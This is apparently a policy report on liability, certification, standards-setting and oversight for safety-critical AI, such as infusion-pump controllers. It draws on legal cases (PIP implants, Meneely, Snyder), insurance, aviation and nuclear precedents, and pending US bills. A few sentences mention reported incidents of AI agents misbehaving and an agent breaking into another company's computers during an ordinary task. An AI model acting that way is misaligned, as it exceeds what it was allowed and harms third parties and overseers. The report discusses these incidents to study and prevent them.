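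Following a standard helps a company in court, because the presumption of conformity makes it harder for the patient to show that the product did not comply with safety law. But a product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that the law requires *or* the safety that the public is entitled to expect. The recitals name life-sustaining medical devices as products from which people may expect an especially high level of safety. A controller that meets regulatory requirements could therefore still be defective.

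### What the product rules leave out

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, a patient there can't enforce the directive directly against a private company. National courts must interpret existing law to match the directive as far as they can, and the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay.

The directive doesn't normally make a hospital liable for using a defective controller. It treats the hospital as a manufacturer if the hospital develops the system for its own use, or if it substantially modifies an existing system without the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. Retraining the controller's model on data from local patients might count as a substantial modification. Otherwise, national law determines whether the hospital is liable, and the patient usually has to prove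 that the hospital was at fault.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such fault claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 after little progress in negotiations. The Future of Life Institute had argued that the proposal did not go far enough, because people injured by general-purpose AI would rarely be able to prove fault, and that providers of general-purpose AI should be strictly liable.

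The withdrawal affects some people more than others. A patient with a physical injury can use the new product rules against the developer, but someone rejected by recruitment software because of her race can't, because those rules don't cover discrimination alone. In October 2026, Jahangir interviewed Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, about these gaps and the case for trying again (*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

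### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

Certifiers are harder to sue, because they neither make the product nor treat the patient. The longest test of their liability in Europe began with Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. French authorities uncovered the fraud in March 2010. Because PIP soon went bankrupt, many women sued TÜV Rheinland.

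French courts have disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A court in Toulon found it negligent in 2013, and an appeal court cleared it in 2015. France's highest court for civil cases, the Cour de cassation, overturned that decision in October 2018 and sent the case to Paris, ruling that TÜV had been obliged to check the implants, Reuters reported. In a separate case covering 20,000 women in 14 countries, the Toulon court had ordered TÜV to pay each plaintiff €3,000, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*.

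TÜV maintained that the fraud was "undetectable" (Medical Xpress, 2018). An appeal court in Aix-en-Provence disagreed in February 2021, in a ruling that covered more than 13,000 women. The court reasoned that TÜV should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between how much approved gel PIP had bought and how many implants it had made (DW, *PIP breast implants*, 2021).

PIP had deceived its auditors with false documents, and the criminal courts treated TÜV as one of the victims. The EU's Court of Justice had ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records, a point TÜV stresses. But the Court also said that a notified body must take all necessary steps once it has evidence that a device may not meet the requirements, and it left compensation to national law. Germany's highest civil court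 then rejected the claim of the woman whose case had led to the ruling.

In May 2023 the Cour de cassation overturned, in whole or in part, 2021 judgments from three appeal courts that had reached very different results. It sent the dispute to the appeal court in Lyon, whose decisions the parties can appeal again, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). The Cour de cassation ruled twice more, in January and June 2024. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, it held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) still cites the same two rulings.

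In France, neither fraud by the manufacturer nor a contract limited to auditing procedures automatically excuses the certifier. EU medical-device rules now require unannounced audits at least once every five years. An AI certifier should look for discrepancies like the one in PIP's gel purchases. For example, if a developer has released twelve versions of a controller but has test reports for only four, an auditor can ask about the other eight without understanding neural networks.

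In the United States, courts have allowed some claims against certifiers. For example, a federal court in Delaware decided in 1967 that Underwriters Laboratories could be liable for carelessly approving a fire extinguisher that exploded. Congress may instead limit such claims for AI. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that a June 2026 draft bill would have required large developers to undergo audits twice a year and shielded the auditors from liability. That shield might attract more auditors, but it would weaken one of their reasons to follow up on warning signs.

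### A diving board and a blood transfusion

A standards body is usually further from the injury than a certifier. The *Hydrolevel* judgment made ASME pay a competitor under antitrust law, but an injured patient would have to rely on negligence, where the main question is whether the body owed the patient any duty of care.

*Meneely v. S.R. Smith* (2000) concerned a teenager in Washington state who dived from a board into a neighbour's pool, hit the sloping bottom and was paralysed. The pool and the board met a standard of the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association. The institute knew from research that some divers could be hurt with this combination, but it neither changed the standard nor warned anyone. A Washington appeals court held that by undertaking to write a safety standard, the institute had accepted a duty to write it with reasonable care. Its share of the damages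 was about $6.6 million, and it later filed for bankruptcy.

William Snyder received blood containing HIV during heart surgery in New Jersey in 1984. No direct test for the virus was available, but blood banks could have screened donors with a hepatitis test that would have identified many of those at risk. The American Association of Blood Banks, which set the industry's standards, had advised against requiring the test. In *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the association owed patients a duty of care. The association inspected and accredited blood banks, and hospitals and state regulators relied on it. The jury had assigned it 30% of the blame, which made its share of the damages $405,000.

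Other courts have found no duty. In 1987 a New Jersey court dismissed a diver's claim against the same pool institute that lost in *Meneely*, because the institute couldn't force anyone to follow its standards. A federal court in Louisiana did the same for the National Fire Protection Association in 1999 after a warehouse fire, because the association doesn't inspect or certify buildings. In 1985 a New York court reached a similar result after a man died inflating a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch wheel. That case involved the Tire and Rim Association, whose standards specify dimensions so that tyres fit wheels.

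Courts have been more willing to find a duty when a standards body knew of the danger, others relied on it to address that danger, and it had some control over whether they complied. By this reasoning, ISO would usually be safe from a suit over an AI standard, because it doesn't certify or inspect anyone. An industry group that wrote tests for AI agents and awarded a badge to the ones that passed would be in a position closer to the blood banks'.

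### Should a standards body have to pay?

The case for liability is that committees respond slowly to evidence when the delay harms other people. The pool institute's inaction harmed divers who had never heard of it. A possible lawsuit gives a committee's staff a reason to read accident reports and reopen a standard before its next scheduled revision. It also gives dissenting members more influence. If a committee ignored a nurse's warning about an alarm, the minutes recording that warning would be damaging evidence.

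Standards bodies reply that they depend on volunteers and modest income. A body that earns a few hundred pounds from each copy of a standard can't insure every pump built to it. The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects many volunteers at non-profits from claims of ordinary negligence, but it doesn't protect the organisations themselves. If a standards body went bankrupt, as the pool institute did, there might be nobody to update its other standards, and an out-of-date standard can be more dangerous than one with a known flaw.

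Liability could also push committees to write vaguer standards. The pool institute had specified dimensions, which a jury could compare with the research. A standard that lets each company decide what risk is acceptable, as the draft risk management standard for the AI Act does, gives a jury much less to criticise.

A narrow duty seems better than either full liability or immunity. A standards body that receives credible evidence that its standard is injuring people should have to investigate and warn users within a reasonable time. It shouldn't have to pay merely because a better committee would have chosen a different number. A body could avoid learning about danger by never collecting reports, so the duty would also have to require it to keep a working address for reports and a record of what it did with them.

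### An overdose after a model update

Suppose a company starts selling an AI pump controller in the EU in 2027. The controller meets the relevant standards and has a certificate from a notified body. It relies on a model that the company rents over the internet. In spring 2028 the model's developer releases an update, the controller begins to misread sudden drops in blood pressure, and a patient suffers a stroke after an overdose.

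The controller worked properly when the company sold it, but the company could not use that as a defence, because the directive excludes it for defects caused by software updates within the manufacturer's control. Those include updates from another company that the manufacturer authorises or consents to. A company that built its product around a rented model would have trouble denying that it had consented. It would be liable to the patient for the whole loss, and so would the model's developer if the model was defective. They could then argue about who should bear the cost.

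If a nurse had approved the dose without reading it, the patient's compensation would stay the same, because the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party is also to blame. The company might be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law.

| Defendant | Probable claim in the EU | Probable claim in the US | What compliance with standards would do |
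|---|---|---|---|
| Developers of the controller and the model | Strict liability for a defective product | Product liability or negligence, unless premarket approval blocks it | Serve as evidence, but not a full defence |
| Hospital | Fault under national law | Negligence, such as ignoring alarms | Help show reasonable care |
| Certifier | Fault under national law | Negligence, though courts vary | Help if it followed up on warning signs |
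| Standards body | Unlikely to succeed | Possible if it knew of the danger and others relied on it | Following its own procedures would help only a little |

The certifier's liability would depend on what it knew. If the company had hidden the model's updates, the certifier could argue that it was deceived, as TÜV did. If the certifier had received complaints about strange doses and waited for the next annual audit, the French rulings suggest that it could be liable.

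Which law applies can also depend on the date of the update. If the company had sold the controller in November 2026, the 1985 rules would normally cover it. But under the new directive's recitals, if an update substantially modifies a product, the product counts as put on the market again when the update takes effect. A patient could argue that the 2028 update brought the old controller under the new rules, and the company would reply that the change wasn't substantial.

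### Insurance

Winning in court is little use if the defendant can't pay. PIP had liability insurance, but the policy covered only women who were harmed in France. In 2020 the Court of Justice decided that the EU's general ban on discrimination by nationality didn't stop an insurer from limiting its cover in this way. The ruling gave women harmed elsewhere an even stronger reason to seek compensation from TÜV.

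EU law now requires medical device makers to have enough financial cover for potential claims, in proportion to the risk and company size. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless the state takes on their liability. The new product liability directive itself doesn't require insurance.

Insurers can also make products safer, because they lose money when an insured product fails. Boiler insurers employ inspectors, and an insurer could similarly refuse to cover a pump controller unless the company retested it after every update. That would give a voluntary standard more force, and the insurer would have a better reason than a certifier to care whether the tests worked.

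AI is harder to insure than boilers because many systems can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 400 hospitals, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a €2 million claim. Claims would cost an average of €800,000 a year. If the failures are unrelated, the insurer will face more than three claims in a year less than once in a thousand years. But if every hospital uses the same model, one bad update could cause 400 claims at once, worth €800 million. The average cost is the same, but the insurer needs far more money in reserve. Some insurers have decided to avoid this risk. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

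### The liability clause in the SAFE AI Act

In the United States, some members of Congress want to put more of the cost on developers. On 2 December 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). In October, Representative Lori Trahan had proposed a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

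The need for such a clause is clearest when an agent breaks into another company's computers while doing an ordinary task. The victim has no contract with the developer and may be unable to show which precaution the developer should have taken. The case of the pump patient is less certain. The patient is a third party, and nobody intended the overdose, but a court might doubt that a wrong dose was an action "against" the patient. The final text would need to specify whether the clause covers a model's mistakes as well as its misconduct.

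Congress would also have to decide whether following a standard gives a developer any protection from liability. An earlier Republican bill, the RISE Act of 2025, offered developers a conditional liability shield in return for disclosing how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, 2025). This would reward openness, but a developer could disclose a weak test and keep the shield. Jacobs called her own bill "a floor – not a ceiling" for state law (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). If that holds in the final text, a developer that met the federal requirements could still face stricter state rules, unlike Medtronic, whose federal approval protected it from Riegel's claim.

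## What institutional changes would safety-critical use require?

Lawsuits and insurance compensate people for injuries after they happen. To prevent an injury, someone has to notice that a change is dangerous and have the power to stop it. There may be no such person when a change made in one organisation causes harm in another.

### One approval, 96 changes

Suppose an agent protocol includes an authorisation message that tells a device what an agent may do and who allowed it. Each authorisation covers one action. Developers complain that agents working overnight keep stopping to wait for someone to approve the next action, so an engineer proposes letting each authorisation last until the task ends.

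A hospital uses an agent to control a pump that delivers a drug for raising blood pressure, and a nurse has to approve each large change in the rate. Under the new version, her approval at 10 p.m. covers everything the agent does until 6 a.m. If the agent reconsiders the rate every five minutes, that is 96 possible changes. At 2 a.m. a sensor slips and the agent raises the rate repeatedly. The pump accepts every increase because the nurse's approval still applies.

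Under present procedures, events would probably go like this:

1. The protocol's maintainers discuss the proposal in public. Reviewers confirm that nobody can forge the new authorisation, and the maintainers accept it. Anyone could have objected, but no nurse reads the issue tracker.
2. The maintainers release the new version with tests that check whether software handles the message correctly.
3. A company that sells the gateway between agents and pumps updates its copy of the protocol software. Its engineers read about a convenience feature in the release notes, and all their tests pass.
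4. The hospital installs the update. The pump hasn't changed, so its manufacturer has nothing to reassess.
5. After the overdose, the hospital reports the injury to the pump's manufacturer, which finds that the pump delivered exactly what the order specified.

The gateway company has the best chance of catching the mistake. If the gateway counts as a medical device, the company must assess the risk of each software change. But it would need an engineer who understood both the new message and how nurses had been using the old one.

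### A design authority for the hospital version

Nobody in this example approves the combination of protocol, gateway and pump. The Certification Working Group described a similar gap in AI generally, where no well-developed "reference architecture" sets out who is responsible for what. As a result, an auditor may not know which company to ask about a claim.

A design authority would keep a list of the messages that devices rely on for safety, and would have to approve any change to those messages before it took effect in hospitals. The US Navy has worked in a similar way since 1963, when the submarine *Thresher* sank with 129 people on board. Its SUBSAFE programme covers the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface, and any work on them needs documented approval. Project managers, who have budgets and deadlines to meet, can choose only from designs that a separate technical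 authority has accepted. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat from 1915 to 1963. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which did not have SUBSAFE certification, though submarine design also improved in other ways over that time.

A design authority would need a permanent engineering staff and would slow improvements. A more serious problem is that nobody owns an open protocol the way the Navy owns its submarines. If a design authority vetoed the longer authorisation for everyone, web companies with no patients to protect would ignore the veto or develop their own version. Its veto should therefore apply only to a hospital profile, a fixed subset of the protocol for use with medical devices. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI standards. General standards would supply the methods, with "hooks"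 where a standard for a particular field could set its own thresholds.

### Independent assessment

In the pump example, the people who checked the change had either written the protocol or wanted to ship a product that used it. A design authority also has a reason to defend a design once it has approved it. An assessor independent of all three would study the hazard in the hospital and give a written opinion before anyone made the decision.

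European railways have required independent review of the hazard analysis for major changes for over a decade. A company that wants to change part of the railway must consider how serious a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and how easily the company could monitor and reverse it. If the change is significant, the company analyses the hazards, including those at the boundary with other companies' equipment, and an independent body checks the analysis. It is hard to tell how many accidents this process has prevented, because railways were becoming safer anyway.

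The railway rules have a loophole because the company making a change decides whether it is significant. Under the same rule, the gateway company would have called the new authorisation minor. Bisconti and Galisai want AI providers to write down in advance which changes will lead to re-evaluation. For the hospital profile, these could include any change to who approves an action or how long the approval lasts.

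Assessments take time and money, and there may not be enough people to do them. The Certification Working Group found too few experts who understand both AI and certification. If it took a year to get an assessor for the hospital profile, hospitals might connect their pumps some other way.

### Incident reports that lead to revision

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The controller had cleared the crew for the approach. They took this as permission to descend, but controllers understood the phrase differently. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the TWA crew.

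The accident led to a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976 so that pilots don't have to report their mistakes to the regulator that can punish them. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the regulator, investigates accidents to find their causes instead of assigning blame. It can't change a rule, but the Department of Transportation must respond to its recommendations within 90 days.

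The response to wind shear is good evidence that accident investigation works. According to NASA, wind shear, a sudden change of wind, caused or contributed to 26 major US airliner accidents near the ground from 1964 to 1985, in which 620 people died. Investigators recognised the pattern, researchers found ways to detect the danger, and in 1988 the FAA ordered airlines to install warning equipment. US airlines have had almost no fatal wind-shear crashes since 1994. Better airport weather radar and pilot training also contributed, but investigators had to identify the problem first.

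Aviation had some advantages because an airline can't hide a crash and flight recorders usually survive it. A patient's death from an overdose can be mistaken for a death from illness, and the developer may have replaced the model before anyone asks what it did.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. The limit is 10 days if someone died and 2 days if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The provider must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it can't alter the system in a way that might obscure the cause. The duty will have little practical effect until the postponed high-risk rules begin, and most injuries from medical devices will remain under medical-device law. National authorities must pass the reports to the Commission, but Article 73 doesn't require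 anyone to inform the committee that wrote the relevant standard, and the committee doesn't have to reopen the standard.

In the meantime, the public depends largely on what developers choose to disclose. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). These disclosures let other developers check their own agents for the same behaviour, but they can come late. *Information Age* reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the Australian government learned of a June breach only in September.

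Incidents can lead to new rules without a formal procedure, but this depends on who is paying attention. After an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought to add model containment language to a bill before Congress (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). A standards body should instead have a deadline like the one in aviation. Within 90 days of an investigator's recommendation, it would have to amend the standard or publish its reasons for not amending it.

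Compulsory reporting takes a lot of work, since somebody has to read the reports and find the few that matter. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) presents California's AI law as a way to gather evidence for later rules, but warns that the state still has to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Companies fear that honest reports will make them look worse than rivals who say nothing, which is a good argument against relying on voluntary reporting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests collecting anonymised reports and protecting whistleblowers.

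Injured people have a stronger objection to the aviation model. US law bars the Safety Board's reports from damages cases so that witnesses will speak more freely, but this can deprive victims of useful evidence. They can still use the facts investigators collected, though not the board's conclusions.

### A regulator that can reject a standard

A committee could respond to every recommendation on time and still choose a weak limit, so someone outside the committee needs the power to reject or change the standard.

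The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes parts of ASME's boiler code compulsory for nuclear plants but adds its own conditions where it finds the text inadequate. It also publishes a list of ASME's optional rules that it hasn't approved. ASME's volunteers still do most of the writing, so the NRC gets their expertise without having to accept all their decisions. For the pump, a medical regulator could accept the hospital profile on condition that no approval lasts longer than 15 minutes.

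The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can judge proposed standards because it employs nuclear engineers. A regulator without AI engineers would probably approve whatever it received, and the Certification Working Group doubts that governments have the trained staff or the budget to hire them. A regulator must also be able to write a replacement standard, as the European Commission can with common specifications. Otherwise, rejecting a standard would leave companies with none, and the threat to reject wouldn't be credible.

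### Expiry dates and interim amendments

Some standards need to change faster than a committee normally works. The National Fire Protection Association can issue a "tentative interim amendment" between editions if three-quarters of the responsible committee agree that the amendment is technically right and that it is urgent. The amendment then goes through the full procedure for the next edition, where opponents get another chance to defeat it.

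An interim amendment can also give people false confidence. Nine days after the first Boeing 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. In December the agency estimated that, without a software repair, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. Boeing hadn't finished the repair when a second aircraft crashed in March 2019. An interim amendment should therefore come with a deadline for the permanent repair and an explicit decision about whether people may keep using the equipment until then.

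Expiry dates deal with standards that nobody has looked at for years. If a rule requiring a nurse to approve every action an agent takes expires after three years, someone has to check whether nurses can still keep up. This work would fall on the same few volunteers.

An expiry date also helps anyone who would prefer no standard, because they only have to delay the standard's renewal. To avoid this, only the right to rely on the old standard for new products should expire, and the regulator should be able to extend that right. Hospitals could then keep their existing pumps unless an investigator found them dangerous.

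### Money, interests and access

Most of these reforms would work better with nurses and patients involved, and their time is fairly cheap. If a nurse's time costs €400 a day, one day a week for 45 weeks a year would come to €54,000 over three years, plus travel. Public money could also pay for an engineer to advise her, since one nurse among fifty specialists may struggle to follow the discussion.

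Disclosure would be even easier to introduce. Standards bodies could publish each participant's employer and, for consultants, any clients with an interest in the draft standard. Some consultants would leave rather than name their clients, so committees might lose useful knowledge.

Free access to standards is already common. The IETF and ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body, both give their standards away. In 2023 a US appeals court ruled that a non-profit could post standards online for non-commercial use once governments had made them part of the law. Bodies that rely on sales would need another source of income. CSET proposes funds to help people get access to AI standards. Government grants could also replace sales income, but a body that depended on them might hesitate to contradict the ministry that funded it. Multi-year grants would reduce this risk.

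### The authorisation message under the reformed procedures

With all six reforms in place, the change to the authorisation message would go differently:

1. The protocol's maintainers accept the longer authorisation for general use, as quickly as before. Because it alters how long an approval lasts, it can't enter the hospital profile without an assessment.
2. An independent assessor works through a night shift with two nurses, whose time the public pays for. They find that one approval could cover 96 changes.
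3. The design authority refuses the change for hospitals. Gateways that follow the profile must now reject the new kind of authorisation, and a test checks that they do.
4. The medical regulator recognises the profile for three years and publishes it free of charge.

If the assessor missed the problem, an investigator would collect the records from the hospital, the gateway company and the agent's developer after the first overdose. The design authority could restore single approvals within days, and the committee would have 90 days to answer the investigator's recommendation.

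This wouldn't solve everything. The agent would still interrupt nurses all night, and a tired nurse may approve changes without reading them. Hospitals would also get useful features months after everyone else.

Five of the six reforms would keep membership open. Anyone could still write drafts and object to them, and public funding would help more people do so. The assessors would be a closed group, but they would work outside the standards body. The design authority is the exception, because a body accountable for a design can't let every participant decide what goes into it. Outsiders could still propose and comment on changes to the hospital profile, but a small appointed group would decide. Giving that group a veto over the whole protocol would also restrict people whose software can't injure anyone.

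### INPO: nuclear companies that inspect each other

The best precedent for an industry doing most of this without new laws is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American electricity companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. According to *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, INPO has no legal authority over the companies but holds them to higher standards than the law requires. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* describes reviews of every reactor about every two years, which have drawn on some 13,000 experts, including many from other power companies. In a closed session each year, INPO shows the companies' chief executives a ranking of plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear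 Power*.

Nuclear plants improved greatly in the following decades. According to a presentation by James Ellis, then INPO's head, plants could deliver about 63% of their maximum output in INPO's early days and 92% later. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical plant fell from about seven a year to none. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites a 1998 MIT model that also linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns.

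INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership had raised plants' output by about 10%. INPO's inspections also didn't prevent a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten through the reactor's lid, leaving only about a centimetre of steel lining.

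INPO's success depended on several conditions. The companies believed that another accident anywhere could ruin them all, which is why Rees titled the main history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*. Federal law also makes reactor owners share the cost of a major accident at anyone's plant. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear policy, argues that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Most of the companies also had their own regional customers, so they lost little by helping each other.

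INPO also needed the NRC's backing. It had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a harsh assessment to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

The standards body would also need to be independent of lobbying. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission suggested that the oil industry set up a safety body like the nuclear industry's INPO. The commission doubted that the American Petroleum Institute should run it, because the institute both writes standards and lobbies for the industry, a conflict that Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* mentions. The industry still put its new safety centre inside the institute.

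The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) keeps its reports secret, which encourages companies to be frank but leaves the public less informed. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found about 12 cases in two years where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had decided not to publish a safety notice because INPO had already warned the industry privately. GAO recommended that the commission publish such notices anyway.

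Some of these conditions are weakening even in nuclear power. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme for new reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Several of the others said it was too early to commit or gave no answer.

AI developers meet even fewer of the conditions. They compete for the same customers, so one company's accident might benefit another, and no law makes them pay for each other's accidents. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the six companies that promised independent audits at the White House in September have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for safety controls by 31 January 2027. But these promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An AI version of INPO would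 need one set of standards for all its members and the right to send one member's engineers into a rival's laboratories.

### Who should be in charge?

The six reforms fit most naturally into a system where standards bodies write the rules and a regulator decides which ones to recognize. This works best where a regulator already knows the use, as with medical devices and aircraft, and less well for a general-purpose model, because no existing regulator covers everything people do with it.

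In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a different system. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to hire a regulator but could choose which one. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to achieve the required outcomes.

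As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 proposed letting the state designate private bodies to certify AI developers, who would then get some protection from lawsuits. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes this approach, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules can't keep up with AI but competing verifiers can.

Private regulators might compete by being lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies selling mortgage investments chose and paid the agencies that rated those investments, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to punish leniency, which it can do when harm is common enough to count. If a private regulator's clients caused 50 injuries a year and a competitor's caused 10, officials would soon notice. But if the harm were a disaster that might happen once in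 20 years, a careless regulator could look as good as a careful one for most of that time.

Under direct public rule-making, officials write the rules and test the systems themselves. They have the best claim to decide how much risk the public should bear, but their rules can take years to write, and the next government can reverse them. They also have to compete with AI companies for staff. The small number of developers makes direct government oversight more practical. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) puts the number of frontier laboratories at roughly five, and suggests that government assessment could be faster and more independent than building a market of private assessors from scratch.

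Public testing looks better for those few developers, since a handful of clients can hardly support a competitive market of regulators. Private regulators make more sense for thousands of companies using AI where mistakes are frequent and easy to measure.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

Three proposals in the US Congress combine these designs in different ways. None had become law by 4 December 2026. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models.

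| Proposal | Who would test models | Main requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Private verification organisations | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Private verification organisations | Government approval before release | Announced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government safety standards | Discussion draft |

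FRONTIER comes closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea. A June draft of the bill would have had the government license the verifiers and made companies pay $1 million for each violation. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the audits could expose trade secrets, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The version that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, but Obernolte hasn't formally joined it.

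MONITOR uses private verifiers too, but the government would decide whether a company could release its model. This would give the verifiers' findings more force. It could also make approval depend on tests run by the company's own contractor, unless the government controlled who did the testing.

SAFE AI comes closest to direct public rule-making. The regulator could limit how fast a company's models gained new abilities. Its sponsors' plan also includes civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. The emergency powers would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that AI can complete would double five times before those measures began.

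All three proposals focus on the developers of the most advanced models. The overdose in the pump example could happen with an ordinary model, because it was caused by a change to a message, and the people who made that change may not develop models. The FDA is better placed to prevent this kind of failure, because it could recognise the protocol's hospital profile without recognising the rest. A company could still choose another design, but it would have to show the FDA why a nurse's approval at 10 p.m. should still count at 2 a.m.
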